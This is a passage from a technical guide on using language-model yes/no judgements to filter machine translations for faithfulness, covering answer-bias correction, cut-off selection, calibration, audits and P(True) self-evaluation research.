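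The models' answers look more like reluctance to approve than a preference for the word "yes" or "no". In both yes/no versions, the models accepted the first option less often than they had picked it before. GPT-4o had picked it 2,129 times out of 3,394, so a consistent model would have said "no" to the disagreement question about 2,129 times. GPT-4o did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than their earlier picks implied. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

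Models that judge other models' work can lean towards yes instead. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This task is closer to judging translations than moral dilemmas or humidifiers are, but a builder can't safely assume a lean in either direction and has to measure it with the model and prompt that the filter will use.

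### Subtracting the score of a blank input

The simplest way to estimate the lean is to ask the question about an input with no content. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) tried this on labelling text as positive or negative. After some worked examples, the prompt gave "N/A" as the text to label, and the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

For a translation filter, the builder keeps the instructions, the definition and any worked examples, and puts "N/A" in place of both the source and the translation. Suppose this blank prompt has a yes/no score of 0.45. The translation in the previous section's example scored 0.90, so

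corrected score = 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45

and its yes-probability falls from 0.71 to 0.61. *Calibrate Before Use* averages the probabilities from three blank inputs, including an empty string, so that the estimate depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

Blank inputs work badly for questions that compare two texts. If the source and the translation are both "N/A", they match, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. *Batch Calibration* describes this problem in tests where Google's PaLM 2 judged whether a sentence answers a question. A pair of blanks pushed the model towards saying that it did. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces the blanks with random words from the data set, but that failed on the same task.

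*Batch Calibration* subtracts the average score of a batch of real items from each item's score. This needs no labels, but it works best when faithful and unfaithful translations are about equally common. If faithful translations score 2.5 on average and unfaithful ones 0.5, the average of an even mix is 1.5, halfway between the groups. If 90% of the translations are faithful, the average is 2.3, and subtracting it would make the filter discard a large share of the faithful ones.

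Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this by averaging over a small labelled set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They found that 100 questions were generally enough. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, their method raised accuracy on simple reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%, while correcting with blank inputs reached 70.8%. The instruction-trained version scored 86.6% before correction, and no method added as much as three points. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to a different model or prompt, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten, so a builder who changes either should measure the lean again.

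### Why one constant cannot improve the ranking

Each of these methods subtracts the same number from every translation's score. As *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, such corrections all amount to comparing the score with a reference point. In symbols, with s for the score and c for the constant,

s − c ≥ 0 exactly when s ≥ c

Subtracting 0.45 and keeping everything at or above 0 therefore keeps exactly the translations that a cut-off of 0.45 would have kept without any correction. The gap between two translations does not change either:

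(s₁ − c) − (s₂ − c) = s₁ − s₂

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the order of the translations, so the AUROC stays the same. In the first section's table of five translations, the unfaithful C had a yes-probability of 0.70 and the faithful D had 0.60. Subtracting 0.45 from their scores lowers these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.49. C still ranks above D, and a filter that requires 0.50 now keeps C and discards D. Bhatt and Ivanova's gains in accuracy are consistent with this, because accuracy depends on where the cut-off is.

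Signal-detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes/no judgements, measures the ability to tell good items from bad ones separately from the readiness to say "yes". Its measure of ability, called sensitivity, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of good items that the judge accepts, F is the share of bad items it accepts, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback would have a d′ of 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% and 46.5%, which gives 1.07. It rejected far more invalid feedback than the others, but this calculation suggests that it was simply stricter. Dong and colleagues showed that the two properties can move separately. With further training they made four models readier to say "yes", without a significant change in sensitivity.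 Accuracy rose where a model had been too cautious and fell where it had been too permissive.

Subtracting a constant is still useful when there are no labelled translations for choosing a cut-off, or when a filter mixes prompts or languages. For example, if the lean is 0.45 for French and −0.30 for Hindi, subtracting each language's lean makes the two sets of scores more comparable. The order within each language stays the same, and improving it requires a correction that varies between translations.

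### Asking the reversed question

A reversed question measures the lean separately for each translation. The filter asks whether the translation is faithful, and then, in a new conversation, whether it adds, leaves out or changes any of the meaning. "No" is now the favourable answer. If e is the model's evidence that the translation is faithful and b is its lean towards the word "yes", then

score for the original question = e + b

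score for the reversed question = −e + b

Halving the difference between the two scores gives e, and halving their sum gives b. If the example translation scores 0.90 on the original question and 0.00 on the reversed one, e and b are both 0.45, the same result as with the blank input. Another translation that scores 1.20 and 1.00 ranks above the example on the original question alone, but below it on the combined score, because its e is only 0.10.

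The lean is likely to vary in this way. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions by whether each of four models knew the answer, believed a wrong answer or had no relevant knowledge. They measured how much more often a model chose the negative answer when it had to say "no" than when it could pick an equivalent statement. This lean was strongest where the model lacked knowledge, and was present in 24 of 28 combinations of model and data set. A filter could therefore reject more correct translations when they involve rare words or specialist subjects. Presenting "Yes" and "No" as lettered options reduced the lean in most cases for three of the four models. Reasoning before answering usually increased it, unlike in Huang's tests of newer models.

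The reversed question must be a true opposite of the original. For example, "Is anything wrong with it?" could also cover clumsy style, which the original excludes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that questions beginning "Is it not..." can encourage agreement, and uses "Is it false that..." as a more neutral form.

A model with a small b in one answer format can still lean in another. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost neutral, at −0.08, when Huang compared opposite yes/no questions. When the answers were the letters A and B, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, even after Huang balanced the letters and their order. A builder who switches from words to letters should therefore run the reversed question again.

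Averaging over several wordings reduces the influence of any single phrase, but the set needs to include reversed questions. Dong and colleagues tried five rephrasings in which "yes" still meant approval, such as asking whether the tool was "appropriate", and with each one at least 15 of 16 models remained too reluctant to say "yes". A reasonable set is one original and one reversed question, each asked once with "Yes or No" and once with "No or Yes" at the end. If the original question scores 0.90 and 0.70 and the reversed question scores 0.00 and 0.20, changing the sign of the reversed scores and averaging all four gives 0.35. This takes four calls per translation, so it too is best kept for translations near the cut-off.

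### Removing credit for fluency

A translation can also get a high score because it reads well. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, note that a judge can assess fluency largely from the translation alone, but can assess faithfulness only by comparing it with the source. Even a judge that is given the source may make little use of it. They tested COMET, a trained metric that scores a translation using both the source and a human reference translation. For good French-to-English translations, replacing the source with an unrelated one lowered the average score only from 0.90 to 0.85, while replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered it to 0.42. Language models may have a similar weakness, since *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) found that these models made better use of a reference than of the source.

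One possible correction is to ask the question twice, once normally and once with the source replaced by a note that it is unavailable, and subtract the second score from the first. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives the difference a precise meaning:

score with source − score without source = ln [P(source | translation, faithful) / P(source | translation, unfaithful)]

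The right-hand side is the evidence that the source adds. The effect of the translation alone on the model's verdict cancels out, including any push towards yes from good English.

Two translations of "Il n'a mangé que deux pommes", with invented scores, illustrate the correction. "He has eaten but two apples" is faithful but stilted, and scores 1.0 with the source and −0.5 without it. "He did not eat the two apples" is natural but wrong, and scores 1.4 with the source and 1.2 without it. The ordinary score, with the source, ranks the wrong translation first. Subtracting the score without the source reverses the order, giving the faithful translation 1.5 and the wrong one 0.2.

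This use of the method rests more on the argument above than on direct tests with translations. Subtracting the full score computed without the source also discards useful evidence, because garbled or implausible text often signals a real translation error. A more cautious version subtracts only a fraction of that score. With a fraction of one half, the two translations get 1.25 and 0.8, which is still the right order. The builder can try several fractions on labelled translations, including zero (no correction), and keep the one with the highest AUROC.

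### Testing the filter on damaged translations

A quick test shows whether the score responds to meaning at all. Whoever builds the filter takes about 50 translations known to be good and makes several copies of each, with one error per copy: a dropped negation, a changed number or two swapped names. One more copy has only a harmless change of wording, such as "just two apples" for "only two apples". The filter then scores every version. Any constant lean cancels out when the score of a damaged copy is compared with the score of its original.

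The results might look like these invented figures:

| Version | Average yes/no score | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | – |
| Harmless rewording | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Negation dropped | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| Number changed | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Names swapped | 2.1 | 0.3 |

This filter detects missing negations and wrong numbers, but swapping names lowers the score barely more than a harmless rewording does. Averages can hide failures on individual items, so it also helps to count how often the damaged copy scores below its original and how often it falls below the cut-off.

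The judge can miss seemingly obvious errors. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports this kind of test on general answers, and in two of its set-ups the judge missed the altered numbers in more than half of 74 answers. Newer models may do better, and the test is easy enough to repeat for each new model or prompt. Passing it is a minimum requirement, because inserted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own mistakes. If the judge misses one kind of damage, the builder can add a separate question about it, such as whether each person does the same thing in both texts, and score the damaged copies again.

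## Choosing a cut-off and working out what it buys

Damaged copies show whether the score reacts to errors, but not where to set the cut-off, because real translations contain a different mix of errors. To choose a cut-off, the builder needs people to label a sample of the translations the filter will judge.

### Labelling a sample

The builder should draw the sample at random. Figures from a few hundred translations in one document apply only to that document. The sample must also include translations that the filter would discard, because kept translations alone give precision but not recall.

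The labellers need to be fluent in both languages and to use the same definition of "faithful" as the prompt. They should not see the scores, which could sway them on doubtful cases. Having two people label some of the same items independently helps, because where their labels differ, the filter's verdict can't match both.

The builder then plots precision and recall against the cut-off. This table gives some points from such a plot, for an invented sample of 400 translations, 320 of them faithful. The last two columns give a weighted total of the mistakes. Keeping an unfaithful translation counts as much as discarding a faithful one in the 1:1 column, and five times as much in the 5:1 column.

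| Cut-off | Faithful kept | Unfaithful kept | Precision | Recall | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 320 | 80 | 80% | 100% | 80 | 400 |
| 0 | 310 | 52 | 86% | 97% | 62 | 270 |
| 1 | 288 | 32 | 90% | 90% | 64 | 192 |
| 2 | 240 | 14 | 94% | 75% | 94 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 164 | 180 |

If keeping an unfaithful translation is as bad as discarding a faithful one, the best cut-off is 0, which is only modestly better than keeping everything. If it is five times as bad (a ratio of 5:1), the best cut-off is 2, although this discards a quarter of the faithful translations. The right ratio depends on the purpose. Someone who translates web text for training can often replace a lost sentence easily, so a high ratio makes sense.

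Many researchers instead choose the cut-off with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *ObjexMT* (2025) did this for a judge model that scores how closely two statements match. On 300 human-labelled items, the best cut-off was 0.66, with a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 97.0%, and the paper kept it for all later results. F1 doesn't account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. In the table, F1 is highest at a cut-off of 0, which is a poor choice at 5:1.

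The cut-off that does best on a sample does so partly by luck. The builder should therefore keep that cut-off fixed, label a fresh random sample and report the figures from the fresh sample. If the builder then changes the cut-off because the figures are poor, that sample has become part of the tuning, and the final check needs another fresh sample.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets a stricter goal for a judge that may decline to give a verdict. It uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen level, with only a small chance, such as 5%, that an unlucky sample leads to a higher rate. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the later items come from the same source, so it no longer applies when the texts change.

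### Turning scores into probabilities

If the builder knows the probability p that a translation is faithful, the costs determine the cut-off directly. Keeping the translation costs (1 − p) × K on average, where K is the cost of keeping an unfaithful one. Discarding it costs p × D, where D is the cost of losing a faithful one. Keeping is cheaper when

p > K / (K + D)

which at 5:1 means a probability above 0.83. The raw yes-probability is often too high for this rule. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, tested a similar score on search results, using Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Of the passages that Jev rated above 0.9, human assessors had judged only 66% relevant.

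Recalibration uses labelled items to convert scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. The simplest method, binning, sorts the labelled translations by score, divides them into groups and gives each translation a probability equal to its group's share of faithful translations. Suppose four groups of 50, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 40%, 66%, 62% and 92% faithful. The third group has only two fewer faithful translations than the second (31 against 33), a difference that is probably due to chance. But a translation in the third group gets a lower probability than one in the second, despite its higher score. Vashurin and colleagues warn that such reversals can change the quality of the ordering substantially and unpredictably.

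Isotonic regression avoids this by fitting a curve that never decreases. Here it merges the two middle groups and gives both 64%. Vashurin and colleagues use a version that also draws straight lines between the groups, so scores within a merged group can get different probabilities. In their tests, both binning and isotonic regression matched actual quality better than simple rescaling for almost every score. They recommend isotonic regression because it also keeps the ordering about as good as before.

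With only a few hundred labels, Platt scaling may be safer because it estimates just two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = a × score + b

If a is 0.5 and b is −0.3, a yes/no score of 3 becomes 1.2, and the probability falls from 95% to 77%. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a and b for Jev on 2,257 labelled passages. This correction cut the calibration error from 0.211 to 0.100 on a later year's queries and a new collection of texts, but it raised the average error from 0.175 to 0.206 across four collections from other domains.

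Calibrated probabilities also let us estimate what share of unlabelled translations are faithful. If three kept translations have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the expected share of faithful ones is the average, 90%. Zhuang and colleagues used calculations of this kind to decide how many results to return for each search. The average F1 was 0.638, about the same as the 0.630 from a cut-off tuned on labels.

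Recalibration, like subtracting a constant, can't make a weak score better at separating good translations from bad ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. When the models answered only the African-language questions they were most confident about, they could attempt 7.6% of the questions before their error rate exceeded their error rate in English. Recalibrating with Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left that share almost unchanged. Ranking the same answers perfectly would have raised it to 51%.

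### The effect of the starting error rate

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 translations are faithful, and that the filter passes 90% of the faithful ones and 40% of the unfaithful ones. It keeps 720 faithful translations and 80 unfaithful ones, so 90% of the 800 it keeps are faithful. The table shows the same filter's results for batches with higher and lower shares of faithful translations.

| Faithful at the start | Kept | Share of kept that are faithful | Unfaithful discarded | Faithful discarded | Share of discards that were faithful |
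|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 650 | 69.2% | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| 800 | 800 | 90.0% | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| 950 | 875 | 97.7% | 30 | 95 | 76% |

The last row has the best output, but mostly because of the translator. Keeping everything would have given 95%. The filter adds 2.7 points, but discards more than three good translations for every bad one. That is worthwhile only if keeping a bad translation does over three times as much harm as losing a good one. At 800, the filter is worthwhile even if the two do equal harm.

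The calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of faithful translations for each unfaithful one:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of faithful passed / share of unfaithful passed)

This filter multiplies the odds that a translation is good by 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25, whatever the batch. Odds of 4 become 9, which raises the share of good translations from 80% to 90%. Odds of 19 become about 43, which raises the share only from 95% to about 98%. When a better translation model becomes available, the builder should therefore reassess whether the filter is worth using.

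The share of translations that pass is not the share that are faithful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about judge models in general. In the example, the filter passes 65% of a batch that is only 50% faithful and 87.5% of one that is 95% faithful. If H and F are again the shares of faithful and unfaithful translations that pass, the true share can be recovered as

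share faithful = (pass rate − F) / (H − F)

For the best batch this gives (0.875 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 95%. The formula can estimate the quality of a new batch without new labels, but it is very sensitive to errors when H − F is small. At a difference of 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the estimate by ten points.

It also fails if H and F change with the model that wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B grade two other models' answers to biology questions. H − F was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When both pass rates were corrected with the same H and F, Gemma 3's came out about 22 points below Qwen's, although its true pass rate was 5 points higher. A builder who changes the translator should therefore measure H and F again, even if the judge and the prompt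 stay the same.

### How much a small audit can show

An audit is a hand check of a random sample of the translations the filter kept. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. If 10% of the sample were still wrong, the interval would be about 4% to 21% for a sample of 50 and 8% to 12% for a sample of 800.

Showing that the filter lowered the error rate is harder, because the rate before filtering is also uncertain. Suppose a separate sample of 200 unfiltered translations contains 30 errors, or 15%. The filter appears to have lowered the error rate by 5 points, but the range for that reduction runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the filter may have had no effect. Labelling one random sample of unfiltered translations and applying the filter to it gives a more precise comparison, because both error rates then come from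 the same items.

Finding no errors in a small audit is also weak evidence that errors are rare. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of kept translations are wrong, an auditor needs to check 59 of them and find no errors, or 299 to claim that fewer than 1% are wrong.

The discards need an audit as well. If the filter discards 20,000 of 100,000 translations and 40 in a sample of 100 discards are faithful, it has removed about 8,000 faithful translations. If 90% of the 80,000 translations it kept are faithful, it has kept 72,000 of about 80,000 faithful translations in total, a recall of about 90%.

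### What disappears with the discards

A filter rarely discards faithful translations at random. It is more likely to discard long ones because they contain more sentences that the judge could wrongly flag. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good sentences, each independently, it passes 98% of good single sentences but only 82% of good ten-sentence passages.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found this pattern in six quality-estimation systems, which score translations without a human reference. They extended professionally edited, error-free translations from one short segment to five. All six systems gave the longer passages lower scores in all ten languages tested. Scores fell by 1.8 to 8.6 points out of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and by 5.4 to 13.5 with Qwen3-8B. These judges list errors instead of answering yes or no, so the effect may be larger or smaller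 for a yes/no score.

Wordiness seems to matter less than the amount of content. When Zhang and colleagues compared longer and shorter translations of the same text, matched for quality, the language-model judges either showed no preference or favoured the longer one.

A cut-off can similarly discard good translations in languages with little training data. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes 24,999 machine-made sentence pairs in Kokborok, a language of northeast India. They averaged only 0.287 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have kept 20% of them. Yet manual inspection found acceptable translations at every score level, even below 0.1. The scores were low because the model behind the measure had never been trained on Kokborok.

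A judge that expects the wording to follow the source closely may wrongly reject idiomatic translations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 translations are idiomatic, and the filter passes 50% of faithful idiomatic translations, 95% of other faithful translations, and 40% of unfaithful translations, idiomatic or not.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translations | 800 (720 faithful) | 716 (684 faithful) |
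| Idiomatic translations | 200 (160 faithful) | 96 (80 faithful) |
| Share faithful overall | 88% | 94% |
| Share idiomatic | 20% | 12% |

The filter has raised average quality but halved the number of good examples of idiom in the training data, a loss that the average alone doesn't show. To catch this, the builder can compare the discard rate across lengths, languages and kinds of text, then read some discards from any group that loses far more than the others. If many are faithful translations, that group needs a lower cut-off.

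Even a filter that removes mostly bad data can remove too much. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) used translated examples to train a model that represents the meaning of texts in African languages. A quality cut-off of 0.67 left about 433,000 examples, and the model averaged 62.5 on a set of benchmarks. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 increased the average to 63.2. Raising it to 0.80 left only 7,500 examples, and the average fell to 58.3.

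In *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*, Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues (2025) compared keeping the best-scoring 1%, 10%, 25% or 50% of translation data. Their filter was a small model trained to imitate ratings by Llama 3.1. For English to German, keeping 25% worked best with this filter. On a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 2.8 points higher than training on all the data. For English to Arabic, keeping 1% was no better than choosing sentences at random.

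In a separate experiment, Waldendorf and colleagues selected sentences for medical content without checking translation quality. The selected data had fewer distinct words than a random selection, as expected for a single subject. One of the resulting English-to-Romanian models began 68 of its test translations with "In cazul" ("in the case"), followed by repeated instructions to take a teaspoonful three times a day. The researchers blame faulty training examples and warn that selecting part of a data set can amplify any biases in it.

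### Why a cut-off does not carry over

A cut-off is specific to one score, and that score's scale shifts with the language, the model and the prompt. The shift between languages can be large. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) ran nine scoring systems on professional translations in 41,412 directions, counting French to English and English to French separately. Even when each direction was judged by the system that scored it highest, the average score was below 0.5 in 18.3% of directions. A single cut-off of 0.5 would therefore discard many professional translations.

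The direction matters because judging depends most on the model's ability in the target language. A judge model's scores were higher when its documentation listed only the target language as supported than when it listed only the source language. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.65 when only the target was listed and 0.41 when only the source was.

Quality can still vary between languages when the cut-off is adjusted to each language's statistics. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in many languages, sets its filtering thresholds separately for each language because a limit on average word length that suits German, for example, wouldn't suit Chinese. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that the documents these filters kept still differed in quality, with Lithuanian ones rated well above the rest for educational value. Keeping the top 80% of translations in every language would have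 the same weakness, because some languages start with many more errors than others.

Human labels in each language are the best solution. Where the budget doesn't allow them, existing professional translations are a partial substitute. The builder can score a few hundred in each direction and choose the cut-off that keeps 95% of them. This limits the loss of good translations but doesn't show how many bad ones get through. The 95% figure may also be too optimistic if the judge was trained on the same translations.

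A new model or scoring method usually needs a new cut-off too. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested cut-offs on data sets and scoring methods other than the ones they were chosen for. For methods that score individual claims, using a cut-off from another data set lowered F1 by at most 0.028. Using one from another scoring method hurt performance much more, and some combinations failed completely.

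Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect, even if the model's underlying judgement hardly changes. When Zhuang and colleagues asked Jev about relevance in eight different ways, the accuracy of its raw probabilities varied widely. Recalibrating them separately for each wording nearly removed the differences. After a prompt is rewritten, the model may therefore rank translations as well as before, but the old cut-off may keep far too many or far too few.

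### What to record

*Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a validation result belongs to the complete set-up, including the model version, prompt, rating scale and threshold. A record of a filter should therefore contain enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Here is an invented example for the cut-off of 2 chosen earlier, checked on 400 fresh translations:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
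| Models | Exact versions of the translator and the judge |
| Scoring | Full prompt, answer spellings counted, correction for answer bias, temperature |
| Texts | French to English, news articles, one to five sentences |
| Cut-off | 2.0, the lowest cost at 5:1 on 400 labelled translations |
| Share kept | 62.5% (250 of 400) |
| Faithful before filtering | 79% (range 75% to 83%) |
| Faithful after filtering | 93% (range 89% to 96%) |
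| Faithful translations kept | 74% (range 69% to 78%) |
| Uneven losses | 30% of single sentences discarded, 55% of longer passages |

Fiedler also recommends stating what the ranges cover. The ranges above account only for chance in which translations were picked for labelling, not for disagreement between labellers.

Discarding low-scoring translations raises the average yes/no score of the rest, whatever their quality, so a higher average is not evidence of better translations. Another automatic score may not be good evidence either. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used each of three quality-estimation systems to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and the selections hardly overlapped. A model trained on one system's selection may learn to produce the kind of translation that system scores highly, without translating any better.

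## Whether the score tracks correct answers to questions

How well a cut-off can work depends on how reliable the score is. Researchers have mostly tested such scores on question answering, where they can usually check the model's answers against an answer key. The procedure is the same as in a translation filter, except that the model judges an answer instead of a translation.

The tests concern two properties, and a score can have one without the other: good ordering, which AUROC and PRR measure, and good calibration.

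### The first experiments with P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, school maths problems from GSM8K, and short Python programs. Each model answered each question at temperature 1 and then judged its own answer as true or false.

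The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The probabilities themselves were less accurate. With a fixed prompt containing six general examples, the largest model gave almost every arithmetic answer a P(True) above 50%, so a 50% cut-off would have kept nearly all of them. P(True) still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones across the tasks, so a cut-off chosen using labelled answers could have discarded more of the wrong ones. Putting twenty solved examples from the same task in the prompt made the probabilities reasonably accurate.

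Good calibration can also be useless for filtering. The smaller models got almost every GSM8K problem wrong, so giving every answer a probability near 0 made them well calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), has the same weakness. If 2% of answers are right, a model that always gives 0% can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but its Brier score is 0.02, much better than the 0.25 from always giving 50%.

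P(True) improved when the prompt included other answers the model had given to the same question. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, followed by a question about whether Monroe was right. Such a list shows which answers recur and may include one that the model rates as better. The gain was significant for short answers but smaller for maths solutions and programs. Translations resemble these longer outputs, since two attempts at a long sentence seldom match word for word.

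### One answer at a time, or several together

Ren and colleagues compared several ways of asking on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. PaLM-2 Large and GPT-3 each wrote four answers per question, and a separate model, which agrees with human judges 90% to 95% of the time, marked them as true or false. Each method picked the answer it rated best. The AUROC measures how well the method's score separated right picks from wrong ones.

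| Method | PaLM-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Sequence probability, adjusted for length | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Choice between lettered answers | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Choice with "none of the above" added | 0.73 | – |
| Yes/no question about one answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Yes/no question with the other answers shown | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Choice, then yes/no, with "none of the above" | 0.75 | – |

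Ranking PaLM-2's answers by its response to the yes/no question was useful, while ranking them without the question was worse than guessing. The same method was no better than guessing with GPT-3. Showing the other answers alongside the question lowered PaLM-2's AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite with their models, so a builder should test that addition before adopting it.

Having the model choose among lettered answers is good for picking an answer but bad for comparing confidence between questions. If two of the four answers are right, they split the probability and each gets a low score. If all four are wrong, the model still has to divide its probability among them. Ren and colleagues therefore added a "none of the above" option and used its probability as a measure of doubt.

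This result and the earlier finding that "none of the above" harmed accuracy and calibration can both hold. The earlier tests required models to select the option whenever it was correct, and they did so too rarely. Ren and colleagues only compared the option's probability across questions, and a reluctance that lowers this probability equally for every question doesn't change the order of the questions.

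The yes/no question helped much less with summaries of Reddit posts, where PaLM-2 reached an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for sequence probability. Like a translation, a summary has many acceptable versions and can be partly good. Inaccurate labels may partly explain the low AUROC, though, because the model that supplied them predicted human ratings correctly only 71% of the time.

### A benchmark with results near zero

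Vashurin and colleagues got much worse results with two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the PRR, where 0 means random ordering and 1 means perfect ordering.

| Questions | Stable LM, P(True) | Stable LM, sequence probability | Mistral, P(True) | Mistral, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a passage (CoQA) | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.63 |
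| Multiple choice (MMLU) | −0.29 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.48 |

They suggest that the models may have been too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. In support, they say that Kadavath and colleagues succeeded with models of at least 70 billion parameters, but the largest model Kadavath and colleagues tested had 52 billion.

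Other results in the benchmark suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. On the first three sets of questions, the base versions of the same two models averaged −0.06 and −0.04, while the chat versions averaged 0.12 and 0.18. This improvement can't come from size, but it may not come from chat training alone, because the chat tests also used different prompts and counted repeated verdicts.

In a separate test, chat models answered questions about individual claims in biographies they had written. A version of Mistral 7B reached an AUROC of 0.62 in English, and the 6-billion-parameter Yi reached 0.61 in Chinese, level with the best method tested. The larger Jais 13B reached only 0.55 in English and 0.53 in Arabic.

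The scoring method may be part of the problem. Vashurin and colleagues describe a score that uses the probability of "True" alone, without dividing by the total for "True" and "False". Suppose one answer gets 0.30 for "True" and 0.10 for "False", and another gets 0.40 for each. "True" is three times as likely as "False" for the first answer and only equally likely for the second, but this score ranks the second higher. Base models may be especially prone to this because they often put a lot of probability on other continuations.

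The −0.29 on multiple-choice questions means that wrong answers tended to get higher scores than correct ones. A model with no information about its own mistakes should have a result near 0. An unsuitable prompt could cause the negative result, as could the model's high confidence in wrong answers.

For GPT-4o-mini, a more capable chat model, P(True) scored 0.01 on CoQA, 0.40 on TriviaQA and 0.32 on MMLU when the researchers estimated it by counting repeated verdicts. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number in a follow-up message gave scores of 0.22, 0.55 and 0.39. Counting may explain some of the gap, because all answers judged "True" every time tie for first place. But counting hardly explains why P(True) was useless on CoQA and fairly good on TriviaQA.

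### Model size and the kind of question

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested the same methods on five newer models. The table compares GPT-4.1 with Ministral 3B, the smallest of the five. The sequence probability is for the most probable of four sampled answers, while P(True) is for a different answer.

| Questions | Model | Correct answers | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, sequence probability |
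|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | Ministral 3B | 36% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 | 56% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | Ministral 3B | 35% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical exams | GPT-4.1 | 42% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Medical exams | Ministral 3B | 20% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly, but its P(True) ordered the answers better only on TruthfulQA. Kapikiran and colleagues compared the five models using the best method for each, and found no trend with size in how well the scores ordered answers. They follow Ren and colleagues in calling this "calibration", but they measure it with AUROC, which depends only on the ordering. The results therefore don't show whether the probabilities were accurate.

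When Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's answers, larger models were better judges, but smaller models' answers were always easier to judge. These effects oppose each other when a model checks its own answers, which could hide the benefit of size. Upgrading the translator and the judge together therefore may not improve the filter.

The kind of question can matter more than the size of the model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice science questions and on TruthfulQA. With Qwen2.5 7B, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the science questions, compared with 0.56 for the length-adjusted probability of the answer. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.67 and 0.59. The unadjusted probability was often a stronger baseline on TruthfulQA, so how useful P(True) looks also depends on what it is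 compared with. The wording of the prompt mattered too, as Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.55 on TruthfulQA with the standard prompt and 0.62 with one that presented the task as an audit.

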